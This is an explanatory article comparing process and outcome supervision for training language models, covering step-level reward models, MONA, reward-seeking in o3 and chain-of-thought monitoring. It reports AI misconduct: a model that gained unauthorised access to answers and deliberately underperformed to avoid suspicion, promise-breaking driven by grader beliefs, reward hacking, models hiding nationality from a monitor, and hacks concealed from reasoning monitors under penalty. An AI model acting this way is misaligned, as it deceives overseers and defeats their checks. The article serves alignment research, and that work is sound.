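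All of these results are about accuracy. *Let's Verify Step by Step* also argues that process supervision is inherently safer and has a "negative alignment tax", meaning that the safer method performs better too. The experiments support the claim about performance, at least in maths, but they did not test the claim about safety.

### Labelling steps by where they lead

Hiring people to label steps is expensive, so the *Math-Shepherd* researchers had a second model finish the problem from each step, as described earlier. If its $N$ attempts reach answers $a_1$ to $a_N$, and the right answer is $a^*$, the "soft" label for the step is the share of attempts that succeed:

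$$y_t = \frac{\text{number of } a_j \text{ equal to } a^*}{N}.$$

The "hard" label is 1 if any attempt succeeds and 0 if none does. The researchers used eight attempts per step, so if the second model succeeds once from a step, that step has a soft label of 0.125 and a hard label of 1. They trained their process reward model on the hard labels, which were easier to fit into standard training software.

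On MATH, the method's reward model picked right answers more often than an outcome reward model did, by between 1.7 and 4.1 percentage points depending on which model wrote the solutions. Step rewards also improved accuracy more when used for training. A 7-billion-parameter model that started at 28.6% on MATH reached 31.3% when trained with an outcome reward model and 33.0% with step rewards. On GSM8K, it rose from 77.9% to 81.8% with the outcome reward model and 84.1% with step rewards.

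Because these labels measure outcomes, they can reward bad reasoning. After the solution crosses out the 6s in 16/64 to reach 1/4, a competent model will nearly always go on to get 50, so the bad step gets a label of 1 where a careful human would give it 0. A sound first step towards a clever method is also wrongly labelled 0 if the second model is too weak to complete the method.

The outcome reward model of Uesato and colleagues already learned to predict, at each step, whether the solution would end in the right answer. Automatic labels estimate much the same thing from eight continuations instead of one. *STRIDE* (2026) goes further and trains a model to turn the final result into written comments on every step. All these methods need a trustworthy check of the answer, so they are least available where process supervision would be most useful, in tasks whose outcomes people can't measure.

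### Why DeepSeek checked only answers

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports how DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero with a reward that added two scores. The accuracy score came from an automatic check of the maths answer or the code, and the format score depended only on whether the model put its reasoning between the right markers. Neither score depended on the quality of the reasoning. The developers suspected that human ideas of how to reason might keep the model from finding better ways.

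During training, R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, an American maths competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its solutions got longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches, although it got no direct reward for doing either.

DeepSeek tried process reward models early on. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) recounts that the developers found it hard to define a single step in general reasoning and to judge whether an intermediate step was correct. They also concluded that a learned step scorer "inevitably leads to reward hacking" and would need repeated retraining.

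They also refused to use learned outcome reward models on reasoning tasks, for the same reason they objected to learned process scorers. They trusted checks that a program could carry out. Programs can sometimes check steps too. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) proposes testing each step against a declared specification of what that kind of step takes in and returns. This avoids relying on a model to judge the step, but it requires steps formal enough to have a specification.

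Rewarding only answers can also leave a model's reasoning hard to read, as it did with R1-Zero, whose reasoning sometimes switched between English and Chinese. For the finished model, R1, DeepSeek added a process measure, a reward for the share of words in the intended language, although this slightly lowered performance. It also used learned reward models for general questions that no program could check. In the last stage of training, it applied the reward model for human preferences only in the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer use risked reward hacking.

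DeepSeek's results are strong evidence that scoring final answers is enough to greatly improve accuracy on tasks where answers can be checked. They don't show whether the reasoning was sound, because an AIME score doesn't measure how many correct answers came from faulty steps.

### What theory says about learning from outcomes alone

In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie prove that, under certain assumptions, learning from total scores is not much harder than learning from a score for every step. The learner looks for step rewards whose sums best match the recorded outcomes, then uses these estimates as if somebody had supplied them. This is like working out the price of each item in a shop from receipts that show only totals.

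Let $H$ be the number of steps in an attempt and $n$ the number of recorded attempts. For any policy $\pi$, let $J(\pi)$ be its true expected reward and $\hat J(\pi)$ its expected reward under the estimated step rewards. With probability at least $1-\delta$, and up to a constant factor,

$$|\hat J(\pi) - J(\pi)| \lesssim H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C \log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Here $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of candidate reward functions. $C$ measures coverage as the largest ratio of how often $\pi$ takes some action in some situation to how often the policy that produced the data took it. For a fixed error, the number of attempts in this bound grows with the cube of $H$, so doubling the number of steps multiplies the number of attempts by eight.

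The proof is difficult because errors can cancel. A shopper who overestimates the price of bread and underestimates the price of milk by the same amount would still get the right total for every receipt containing both. A new policy that bought only bread would expose the mistake. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie show that it is enough for the data to cover the individual steps. The data don't have to cover every complete path the new policy could take, which would be hopeless for long tasks. If many paths pass through the same situation, an error before that point would have to cancel against whatever followed, and it can't do that for every combination of beginnings and endings.

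The theorem assumes that the data already exist and that the outcome equals the sum of the true step rewards. A lucky solution with a total of 1 is then as good as a sound one, so the theorem is about how efficiently a learner can get good outcomes, not whether it reasons well. A language model's "situation" is also usually all the text so far, so different paths almost never reach the same situation. The paper acknowledges that covering the steps then amounts to covering whole solutions. Outcome data may still be nearly as good as process data, but $C$ can be so large that the guarantee is of little use for either kind of data.

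Results are more mixed when a model learns from attempts it chooses itself, as in reinforcement learning. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, give an algorithm that learns efficiently from outcomes in many such problems. But they construct a two-step problem in which the number of attempts needed grows exponentially with the number of features that determine the reward. With a reward for each step, the number of attempts grows only with the square of the number of features. They add that estimating rewards first and then planning, which works for existing data, can fail completely when the model chooses its own attempts, because it may keep making attempts that teach it nothing.

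Jia, Rakhlin and Xie also have a result about automatic step labels. Suppose a model can take route A or route B, each with two steps, and its current chance of success is 0.7. The table gives its chance of success from each point if it takes the best second step.

| | After step 1 | After step 2 | Sum of chances | Sum of changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route A | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| Route B | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.2 |

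Route A is better because it ends in certain success. If the developer rewards each step with the chance of success after it, as soft labels would, route B scores higher because it looks promising for longer. If the developer rewards the change in that chance, the total is the final chance minus 0.7, and route A scores higher. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* proves that rewards of the second kind, called advantages, always preserve the best policy, and that rewards of the first kind can, in a bad case, lead to a policy that falls at least a third short of the maximum reward. This loss need not occur in practice, and *Math-Shepherd* improved accuracy using a cruder version of the first kind.

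This is a special case of the condition described earlier, that every action with the highest total step reward must also be among the best for the final result. The condition comes from research on agents that learn from the results of their own actions while their weights stay fixed. In *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?*, Wu, Wang and Yao (2026) warn that a step score based only on the latest evidence can easily violate it. For example, such a score might reward an agent for a search that repeats what an earlier one already found.

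Researchers tested this on a task in which a model could pay for evidence from various tools before guessing a hidden target. Models trained on outcome rewards learned to make different decisions from those trained on process rewards. When the researchers brought the process rewards closer to the outcome, the decisions shifted accordingly.

### Combining the two signals

Checking only answers has a drawback on hard problems because, under group relative policy optimization, a model learns nothing from the reward when all its answers to a question fail. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time will fail all eight of its attempts about two-thirds of the time. In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) found that a 7-billion-parameter model failed every attempt on about 42% of MATH problems before training, and on 39% after one pass through the data.

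Their solution is to let the answer check decide whenever it can, and to consult a process reward model only when every answer fails. Each step then gets credit for its own score plus the scores of all later steps:

$$c_t = r_t + r_{t+1} + \dots + r_T.$$

The algorithm then compares each credit with the average across all the attempts at that problem, as it normally does with rewards. The model therefore gains nothing from a trick that raises every step's credit by the same amount, such as a writing style the scorer rates highly. Agrawal and colleagues report that average accuracy on six benchmarks rose by about 20% for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 12% for the one with 7 billion. When they trained directly on combined step scores instead, those scores went up while the share of correct answers stayed flat. This reward hacking of a process measure is the finding here most relevant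 to safety.

VeriGate also has weaknesses. It relies on the process reward model for the hardest problems, but the paper's comparison shows that step scores match correctness much less well on harder datasets. The credit formula also seems to favour solutions with more steps. The first step gets a credit of 5 in a ten-step solution where every step scores 0.5, but only 2.7 in a three-step solution where every step scores 0.9. When some answers succeed, only the answer check counts, so a model that crosses out the 6s still gets full reward.

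*Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents* (Zheng, Mo and colleagues, 2026) combines the signals differently, for AI agents that operate a phone. A language model reads successful attempts at a task and extracts milestones from them, such as "Search button clicked". In later attempts that succeed, only steps that reach a milestone earn extra reward. Failed attempts get partial credit for the milestones they reached. The milestone reward shrinks as training goes on, so the final result counts for more and more.

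On AndroidWorld, a benchmark of phone tasks, a 7-billion-parameter model succeeded 32.8% of the time before training. This rose to 36.2% with process rewards, 39.7% with outcome rewards and 44.0% with both. For a 3-billion-parameter model, process rewards did slightly better than outcome rewards (27.5% against 26.7%), and combining them reached 31.0%. Zheng and colleagues emphasise the hardest tasks, where outcome rewards lowered the larger model's success rate from 14.3% to 9.5% and the combination raised it to 19.0%. Those percentages are consistent with three, two and four successes in 21 tasks, which is too few to show much. All these figures measure only whether the agent completed the task, not whether it acted safely while doing so.

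Process reward models have so far succeeded mostly on the kinds of task on which researchers first tested them. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites findings that they typically do poorly on maths problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH, and do worse than general language models prompted to criticise each step. *PRO-Step* (2026) notes that research on them still concentrates on formal reasoning, where logic settles whether a step is correct. It extends them to models that look up documents, where the scorer must judge both whether a step follows and whether the retrieved text supports it. *BioPRM* (2026) extends them to laboratory protocols in biology. Work of this kind often lacks the easy, reliable answer check that researchers could use in maths to keep step scores accurate.

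## The argument that supervising process makes AI safer

Supporters of process supervision have argued that it makes AI safer as well as more accurate. Stuhlmüller and Byun set out the safety argument in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, their 2022 essay on why Ought builds process-based systems. They say that the essay contains almost no new ideas, and give most of the credit for any new ones to Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, and Jonathan Uesato, who led the 2022 comparison on grade-school maths. The argument has four premises:

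1. Developers can't specify a long-term objective like "don't cause side effects we would dislike if we understood them". They have to use measures that don't fully separate what is good from what seems good.
2. More capable systems will be better at raising those measures. If the easiest way to do so is to tamper with sensors or corrupt institutions, this will eventually happen.
3. For some important work, such as forecasting decades ahead, outcome data are very expensive or impossible to get.
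4. A supervisor can often judge the steps of such work without seeing the results.

Stuhlmüller and Byun conclude that developers should break long tasks into short ones that people understand, and supervise those. They want developers to start early, because they expect outcome-based systems to be hard to abandon once entrenched.

### Reward-seeking in current models

The first premise is fairly safe, since an imperfect reward can nearly always be gamed. The second is a prediction. Stuhlmüller and Byun wrote in 2022 that AI systems were not yet good at gaming metrics, but this is no longer true. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) recounts an example from Anthropic's documentation of its Claude Mythos model. The model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers to a task, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because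 a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

To find out whether training makes such behaviour more likely, Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI studied versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in its reinforcement learning. They were looking for reward-seeking, their term for a model acting on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. This is hard to detect because a model that pursues high grades and one that pursues good code will behave the same way as long as the grader rewards good code.

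The researchers therefore changed what the model believed. They made two copies and trained each on a different set of invented documents. According to one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. The researchers used training because the model might have disbelieved the same claims in a prompt or recognised a test. They then gave both copies coding tasks that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

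| Version of o3 | Documents say the grader rewards finishing | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap between the two copies grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The late version was already breaking its promise at close to the 87% rate before it received any documents, so the 9% is more informative. It suggests that the model's honesty depended heavily on whether it expected honesty to be rewarded.

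The researchers found a similar trend when the disagreement was over trivial coding style, such as whether to use double quotes. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, later versions sided more often with the grader against users or developers, while their choices between other authorities changed much less. The trend was stronger in some evaluations than in others. None of these versions had received safety training, so the results describe the effect of reinforcement learning for capability alone, not how the released o3 behaved.

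Learning to cheat seems to make reward-seeking worse. The grader's supposed preferences shifted the behaviour of gpt-oss-120b, an open model, by 33 percentage points on average, and by 86 points when the model had been trained to cheat on tests. Højmark and colleagues also cite 2025 research, including work by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, in which training on overt reward hacking increased misbehaviour on prompts unlike those used in training. Developers can partly prevent this by telling the model during training that the hack is allowed, so that using it is no longer disobedient.

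Theory also gives a reason to expect more reward-seeking. Working out what the grader rewards is useful in every training environment, while a trick that works in one may be useless in the next. *Physics of RL* analyses a simple mathematical model and finds that reward-seeking can come to dominate even if it is very rare at first, provided the training is diverse enough. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, similarly predicts that more varied training, for the same amount of computing, favours strategies that work across environments.

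However, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) did not replicate the o3 result on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. This was a single attempt, and the results may differ because o3's training was longer or more varied, or because of something else about o3.

On balance, this evidence supports the second premise, but it doesn't yet favour process supervision. Process supervision still needs a grader to score the model's steps, so changing what the grader looks at may not be enough.

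### Judging steps before the results are known

The third premise is hard to dispute. Nobody can train a model on the thirty-year effects of a policy by waiting thirty years for each result. Developers could train on early indicators instead, but the problem described in the first premise also applies to these. Stuhlmüller and Byun also worry that AI that learns only from outcomes will improve fastest where feedback is quick and plentiful, such as at keeping people engaged with videos or persuading them in short conversations, and more slowly at governance or AI safety research, where feedback is scarce.

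They support the fourth premise with examples of people who trust a result because of the reasoning behind it. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its modules and deployment plan well. Archaeologists trust their estimates of the age of the first stone tools because they can date the surrounding sediment from traces of the Earth's past magnetic field.

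But people trusted these steps partly because of earlier results. Engineers learn which designs work by testing them. Even Ought's own example of a good process, a literature review on whether iron supplements would help a particular person, has the reviewer check whether each study is a randomised controlled trial, and so whether somebody measured the outcome properly. Supervisors are best at recognising good steps in fields with a long record of results, so they are likely to be worst at it in fields like long-range policy, where the lack of results makes process supervision most attractive.

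### How MONA works

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind turned the idea into a training method, "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval", and tested it. They wanted to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an AI needs at least two steps together to get an undeserved reward. An early step can corrupt the evaluation of a later one, so an overseer may find nothing wrong with any single step.

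In ordinary reinforcement learning, training gives an action credit for its own reward and for the rewards that come after it. The credit for the action at step $t$ is

$$r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots,$$

where $\gamma$ is a number up to 1 that can make later rewards count for less. This is how a model learns to prepare for something several steps ahead, including a hack. MONA cuts off everything after the first term and adds a forecast:

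$$r^I_t + r^A_t.$$

Here $r^I_t$ is the immediate reward, and $r^A_t$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing the action's results. The model can still learn to plan ahead, but only by taking steps whose value the overseer can foresee.

For example, suppose a model first writes tests for a program and then writes the program. It gets a reward of up to 0.1 for correct tests and up to 1 for code that passes them. Its code passes 60% of a thorough set of tests and all of an easy set.

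| Tests | Reward for tests | Reward for code | Credit for writing the tests, ordinary training | Credit for writing the tests, MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Easy | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.1 |

Ordinary training teaches the model to write easy tests. MONA gives easy and harder sets of tests the same credit, so the model has nothing to gain by making its later work easier. The overseer doesn't need to notice that the tests are too easy, or even to have thought of the problem.

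Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent trained this way has no incentive to control later situations or later rewards. They also prove a result about performance. Suppose the overseer's forecast is exactly the reward that an expert could expect to earn by taking over after the agent's next step. The agent then does at least as well as the expert:

$$V_{\text{MONA}}(s) \ge V_{\text{expert}}(s),$$

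where $V(s)$ is the total expected reward from situation $s$ onwards. This is because the agent could always choose the step that the expert would have taken, and departs from it only when another step has a better forecast. MONA can therefore improve on imitating people. If the forecast assumes the best possible continuation, the agent's behaviour is also the best possible. But a real overseer has no such exact forecasts, and both results measure performance by the reward itself, which may be flawed.

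### What happened in the experiments

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments they designed to make reward hacking possible and easy to detect.

In the first task, a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, wrote tests and then code. A second copy scored the tests for validity and correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, then code that passed them without solving the problem. It earned a high measured reward but scored low on separate, high-quality tests. With MONA, the measured reward was lower but the code was better. The model was already so good at programming that the researchers had to instruct it to be a "bad programmer" to leave room for improvement, and they suspect that this affected the training in subtle ways.

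In the second environment, the model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the applicant using only the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in that text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. Models with ordinary training scored higher than should have been possible without knowing the nationality, yet they almost never triggered the monitor, because they had learned to hide the nationality in the tone of the rewritten text. One applicant was a teacher who earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. The model described this as a very low ratio of debt to income when the applicant was Welsh, and as a thin margin that needed careful consideration when the applicant was English.

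To confirm that nationality was causing the decisions, the researchers changed only the nationality in each application. The ordinary model's performance fell sharply, while the MONA model's did not. The MONA model scored about as well as possible without using nationality. The monitor made little difference. In one run the researchers accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, and it still hid the information.

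The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid on which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it detects a box going in, so an agent that first blocks the camera can score twice. Agents learned this trick under ordinary training but not under MONA. The researchers also tested settings in between, in which training counted rewards a few steps ahead. Counting rewards further ahead tended to improve performance but also made hacking more common. When the overseer's forecasts were poor, training had to count rewards further ahead for the agent to do the task well, but some settings still gave strong performance without hacking.

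In their main comparison, Farquhar and colleagues gave both methods the same rewards at every step. The ordinary models were therefore also under a kind of process supervision, and they hacked anyway. Scoring steps rewards a process that looks good, but if the final result also counts towards the early steps, a model learns a process that looks good and secretly serves the final score. The protection in these experiments came from not counting the final result towards the early steps. The overseer could still take results into account, and the models earned rewards for code that passed tests and for loan decisions that matched the data.

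This evidence comes from simple settings. Each language-model task had only two steps, and the researchers chose tasks on which ordinary training would go wrong. They also tried a fourth environment, where two agents bid against each other in repeated auctions and could earn more by agreeing to take turns winning at low prices. The agents experimented with collusion, sometimes by encoding their limits in their bids, but never settled on it, so ordinary training produced no lasting hack for MONA to prevent.

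### Forecasts that depend on results

MONA's protection depends on how the overseer makes the forecast. In another version of the loan experiment, a separate model with fixed weights read the summary and made the decision, and the researchers scored the summary by the result. The hacking came back. The model being trained learned to convey nationality through the summary's tone, and the fixed model's decisions reflected it.

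The same problem affects much of the research on step scores. Farquhar and colleagues rule out automatic labels like those in *Math-Shepherd*, because checking where a step leads makes the score depend on the observed result again.

An overseer can score a step by forecasting its value, by observing its full outcome, or by many methods in between. The most cautious overseer approves only steps that would help the overseer itself finish the task. A less restrictive overseer predicts whether a step will be useful to the agent, so the agent can carry out plans that the overseer could understand but not have produced. Farquhar and colleagues expect this second approach to be the right choice in many cases. An overseer could also consult a prediction market, where people bet on results. In the loan task, though, traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high reward without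 mentioning that the method was improper. If the overseer instead waits for the real result and scores the step by it, the method is ordinary reinforcement learning.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) began to test these options. Heath repackaged the published code and checked DeepMind's released data. In that data, a neural network hacked 91.5% of the time after ordinary training and did the intended task 7.7% of the time. After MONA, it never hacked and did the intended task 99.9% of the time. These figures confirm the original report, but Heath did not independently repeat the neural-network training.

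The new part of the study replaced the exact forecast with a learned one. Heath trained one model to predict whether a step would lead to the intended behaviour and another to predict whether it would lead to hacking, and used the difference between the two predictions as the reward. The best agent did not hack, but it completed the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, so it had probably not learned enough to do the task or to hack it. The experiment therefore does not show whether a learned overseer can prevent hacking without losing most of the performance.

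### Steps that the supervisor does not understand

In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move, now known as Move 37, against the champion Lee Sedol. It looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. A supervisor scoring moves before seeing their results would have given it a low score. If AI models come to know more than their supervisors, supervisors could often give good decisions low scores.

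MONA's designers would rather have a model that never learns plans people can't understand, even though some of those plans may be brilliant discoveries. Others may be bad plans that exploit a flaw in the reward, and the designers think people won't always be able to tell which is which. A surprising win in Go is still a win because the reward is perfectly specified, but most other work has no such reward. To help the overseer understand more plans, they suggest having the model explain its proposals or commissioning research on the likely consequences. Stuhlmüller and Byun would similarly give supervisors AI tools to evaluate decisions in advance.

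A more serious difficulty is that even an ordinary step may make sense only to whoever has been doing the work. Suppose a model has spent two weeks investigating faults in a payment system and proposes raising one time limit from 30 to 45 seconds. A reviewer may be able to see that the change is harmless, but might have to repeat much of the investigation to see that it is the right one out of hundreds that look just as sensible. Training the model only on the reviewer's opinion would also give it no separate reward for finding the change that works.

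Even a human employee who cares nothing for a project knows that there will be a performance review next quarter and that people will remember a failure. Training under MONA deliberately removes that kind of incentive, so the project depends on the reviewer to recognise what will move it forward. This may be practical for work that divides into self-contained pieces, but for long investigations, a good enough review could take nearly as much effort as doing the work.

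### The cost in capability

Stuhlmüller and Byun themselves raise the next objection, that a developer can nearly always improve a system on any one metric by training the whole system on that metric, even though people can then no longer interpret its parts. They concede that end-to-end training has usually won in machine learning, as it did over structured systems for vision and language, and that companies using it in other areas may outcompete those that supervise process. DeepSeek's success with rewarding final answers has since made this worry more pressing.

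They hope that process-based systems could sustain themselves. If one component proposed a change that raised overall performance but made the system harder to understand, another would reject it. A commenter on the essay asked why anyone under strong pressure to optimise for results would include that second component. The commenter thought cost was a more likely reason for modular systems to win. For instance, a company building a robot arm could combine a general vision system with a general movement system, which would be cheaper than training a new system for each use. That would keep the parts separate, but it wouldn't ensure that anyone supervised their reasoning.

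The coding experiment supports a better reply. The MONA model earned a lower measured reward but wrote better code. Where ordinary training leads to serious reward hacking, process supervision may therefore produce the better product. But developers and customers who judge only by the measured reward will choose the worse model. Competition would favour the safer method only if somebody had a reliable, separate measure of the results.

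MONA has a real drawback where hacking is rare, and Farquhar and colleagues advised against using it on the models of early 2025. They recommended better monitoring first, and MONA for cases where even a low rate of disguised failures would be intolerable. They did not estimate how large the drawback would be on realistic work, so it is hard to predict how many developers would accept it voluntarily. Stuhlmüller and Byun expect people to switch to supervising process for the most important uses if early advanced systems cause trouble, provided somebody has worked out how to do it by then. They also say that laws, perhaps similar to existing ones on algorithmic transparency, could strengthen the case for supervising process.

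### Gaming the approval

Training a model on approval gives it an incentive to win approval by any means, including misleading arguments. The proof about MONA's incentives shows that the method removes the agent's incentive to influence later rewards, but not its incentive to influence the overseer's opinion of the current step.

In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) give an example of how this can happen when a judge scores work on its own. They trained a language model as an auditor to investigate other models for hidden bad behaviour. They first rewarded it for how concerning its findings were, then tried a yes-or-no reward on models in which they had planted a behaviour to find. Both rewards failed because the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions it had not established.

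A judge that compared two investigations of the same model was harder to game. The researchers also had to include models with nothing to find, to keep false alarms rare. A small model trained this way scored slightly higher than a much stronger one on audit quality, 72.7 to 68.0. The judges assessed investigations, not single steps in advance, so this is only indirect evidence about MONA, but it suggests that how easily approval can be gamed depends heavily on its form.

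Farquhar and colleagues reply that gaming within one step is usually less dangerous than a scheme spread over many, because the overseer has less to check and the model has fewer chances to undermine the checking. In their coding task, for example, a model could cheat in a single step by listing the expected answer to each test, which anyone who reads the code can see. MONA doesn't prevent this, or stop a chatbot from flattering a user in a single reply. The overseer has to make each step small enough to evaluate and too small to do unacceptable damage. For a very capable model, that might mean very short steps, and the researchers don't know how short.

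### Where the model's competence would come from

A last objection is that a step can include a lot of thinking that the overseer does not score. In MONA, a step ends when the model receives a reward or a response from its environment, so a model could think for hours within one step, and the overseer would score only the proposal it then made.

To write excellent proposals for hard problems, the model would need to learn to plan, look for unusual solutions and predict its supervisor's reactions. It could use the same abilities to pursue other goals. Training would never reward it for anything that happened after the next proposal, but it might still acquire longer-term goals. For example, a model that wanted a project to succeed would usually write proposals that its supervisor liked, so training would reinforce the goal along with the proposals. The supervisor might discover the goal only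 when the model had a chance to act on it harmfully. Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA doesn't guarantee against this. It removes one incentive to hack, but a model may still hack because of a character it acquired in some other way.

How much this matters depends on how the model became competent. If it learned mostly by imitating human writing, its plans will probably resemble human plans, and a supervisor has a good chance of following them, but the model may not be much better than people at hard problems. If it learned mostly through reinforcement learning on long stretches of unseen thinking, it may become far more capable, but the supervisor will know much less about how it reaches its proposals.

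Stuhlmüller and Byun's version of process supervision addresses this more directly than MONA does. They want to limit how much computation happens out of view and to give every component a role that people understand. They expect hidden goals to be most dangerous when a model can conceal knowledge on the scale of whole new branches of science, and less dangerous when it knows only a few facts that people don't. But these limits may also prevent the model from solving the problems people most want help with. Developers could let a model think for longer at less risk if they could read its thinking, so it matters whether its written reasoning stays informative once training scores it.

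## What happens when a model's written reasoning is scored

When a developer uses a model's chain of thought only to detect problems, a monitor, usually another language model, reads the reasoning and flags anything suspicious for someone to investigate. The reasoning becomes a target once the monitor's verdict changes the reward. If $R$ is the reward for the task, $m$ the monitor's score for how suspicious the reasoning looks, and $\lambda$ the size of the penalty, the model trains on

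$$R - \lambda m.$$

When $\lambda$ is zero, the monitor only detects.

Suppose a model gets a reward of 1 for passing some tests. It can always pass by cheating, while an honest attempt passes 40% of the time. The monitor scores reasoning 1 if it mentions cheating and 0 otherwise, and the penalty is 0.8.

| Behaviour | Average task reward | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheats and mentions it | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
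| Works honestly | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Cheats without mentioning it | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The penalty gives honest work a higher reward than cheating that shows in the written reasoning, as the developer wanted. But cheating that the reasoning doesn't mention still gets the full reward, so training will favour it if the model ever tries it.

### Why reasoning is informative while nobody scores it

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why a chain of thought can reveal what a model is doing. The first is that the model needs it for hard tasks. Nearly all leading language models pass information through a fixed stack of layers for each piece of text they write, and later layers can send information back to earlier ones only through that text. A long enough calculation therefore has to go through the chain of thought, which people can usually read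 because the model learned to write from human language. The second reason is that models often reason in writing out of habit, even when they don't need to. Habit is a weaker basis for oversight than need because training can change it more easily.

Ordinary reinforcement learning on final answers also doesn't directly reward a model for making its reasoning look good. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) compares the chain of thought to a private space where a person can think without being punished. Training favors whatever reasoning helps the model reach a high-scoring answer, which can include an openly stated plan to cheat.

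OpenAI tested how much monitors gain from reading a model's reasoning, using 13 evaluations across 24 environments. In almost every setting, a monitor that read the reasoning predicted the model's behaviour substantially better than one that saw only its actions and final outputs. Monitors did very poorly on one test of whether the reasoning revealed sycophancy, a model's tendency to please users too much. Two of OpenAI's large reinforcement learning runs did not noticeably reduce what monitors could detect, though two runs is a small sample.

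Unscored reasoning is still far from a full record. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) found that models often reached right answers to grade-school maths problems through invalid reasoning, especially on harder problems, even though no monitor was involved.

### What changed when training penalised the reasoning

In 2025 Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI used one language model to monitor the reasoning of a second as it worked on coding tasks. This caught reward hacking much better than monitoring the second model's actions alone. They then trained the second model with a reward that was reduced when the monitor flagged its reasoning about a hack. A little of this training improved the model's behaviour. With more, it still hacked at a significant rate, but its reasoning no longer revealed the intention. OpenAI has since had a policy against grading its models' reasoning during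 training.

Google saw a similar change in a training run where it accidentally scored the model's written reasoning with a penalty for taking shortcuts. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the run as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. The run was small and did not contribute to any production model. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26% more common in the solutions. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

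If those features track the number of hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end of the run for every 100 at the start, and silent hacks rose from about 11 to about 46. Anyone who judged the run by the model's vocabulary would have thought hacking had fallen by more than half.

In a comparable Google run where the training signal did not depend on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline. However, the decline appeared in only one small run, and even at the end of that run the model mentioned nearly two-thirds of its hacks.

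It is unclear how much scoring it takes to do damage. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, reports that Anthropic exposed the reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview to the reward in about 8% of training episodes. The same error affected two earlier models. Redwood suggests checking for such errors by changing only the reasoning in a sample of attempts and seeing whether the reward changes.

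OpenAI made a similar mistake with several models. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of training attempts, and the company found no clear loss in what monitors could detect. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* calls this moderately strong evidence that the training did no harm, but notes that it could miss a rare effect. For example, the model might mention a desire for power in one in a thousand of the affected attempts, and the grader might mark down only those, which would be about 15 in every million training attempts. The model could then learn to stop mentioning that desire, which an overseer would most want to know about, while an overall score for monitorability might not change.

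### Useful but fragile

Korbak and about 40 co-authors from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and elsewhere regard this kind of monitoring as a valuable extra layer of safety that developers could easily lose. Scoring the reasoning directly is one way to lose it. Reinforcement learning on a much larger scale might also make the reasoning drift away from readable English, and new designs might let models think at length without writing anything down. Even a developer who never scores the reasoning may weaken monitoring by reading the reasoning to find loopholes, fixing them, and training again. The hacks that survive many rounds of this will tend to be the ones that the reasoning didn't reveal.

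Korbak and colleagues want developers to measure how well monitors can read their models, publish the results and take them into account when deciding what to train and release. They think a developer might reasonably use process supervision, which scores the reasoning, if it made a model much safer and only slightly harder to monitor.

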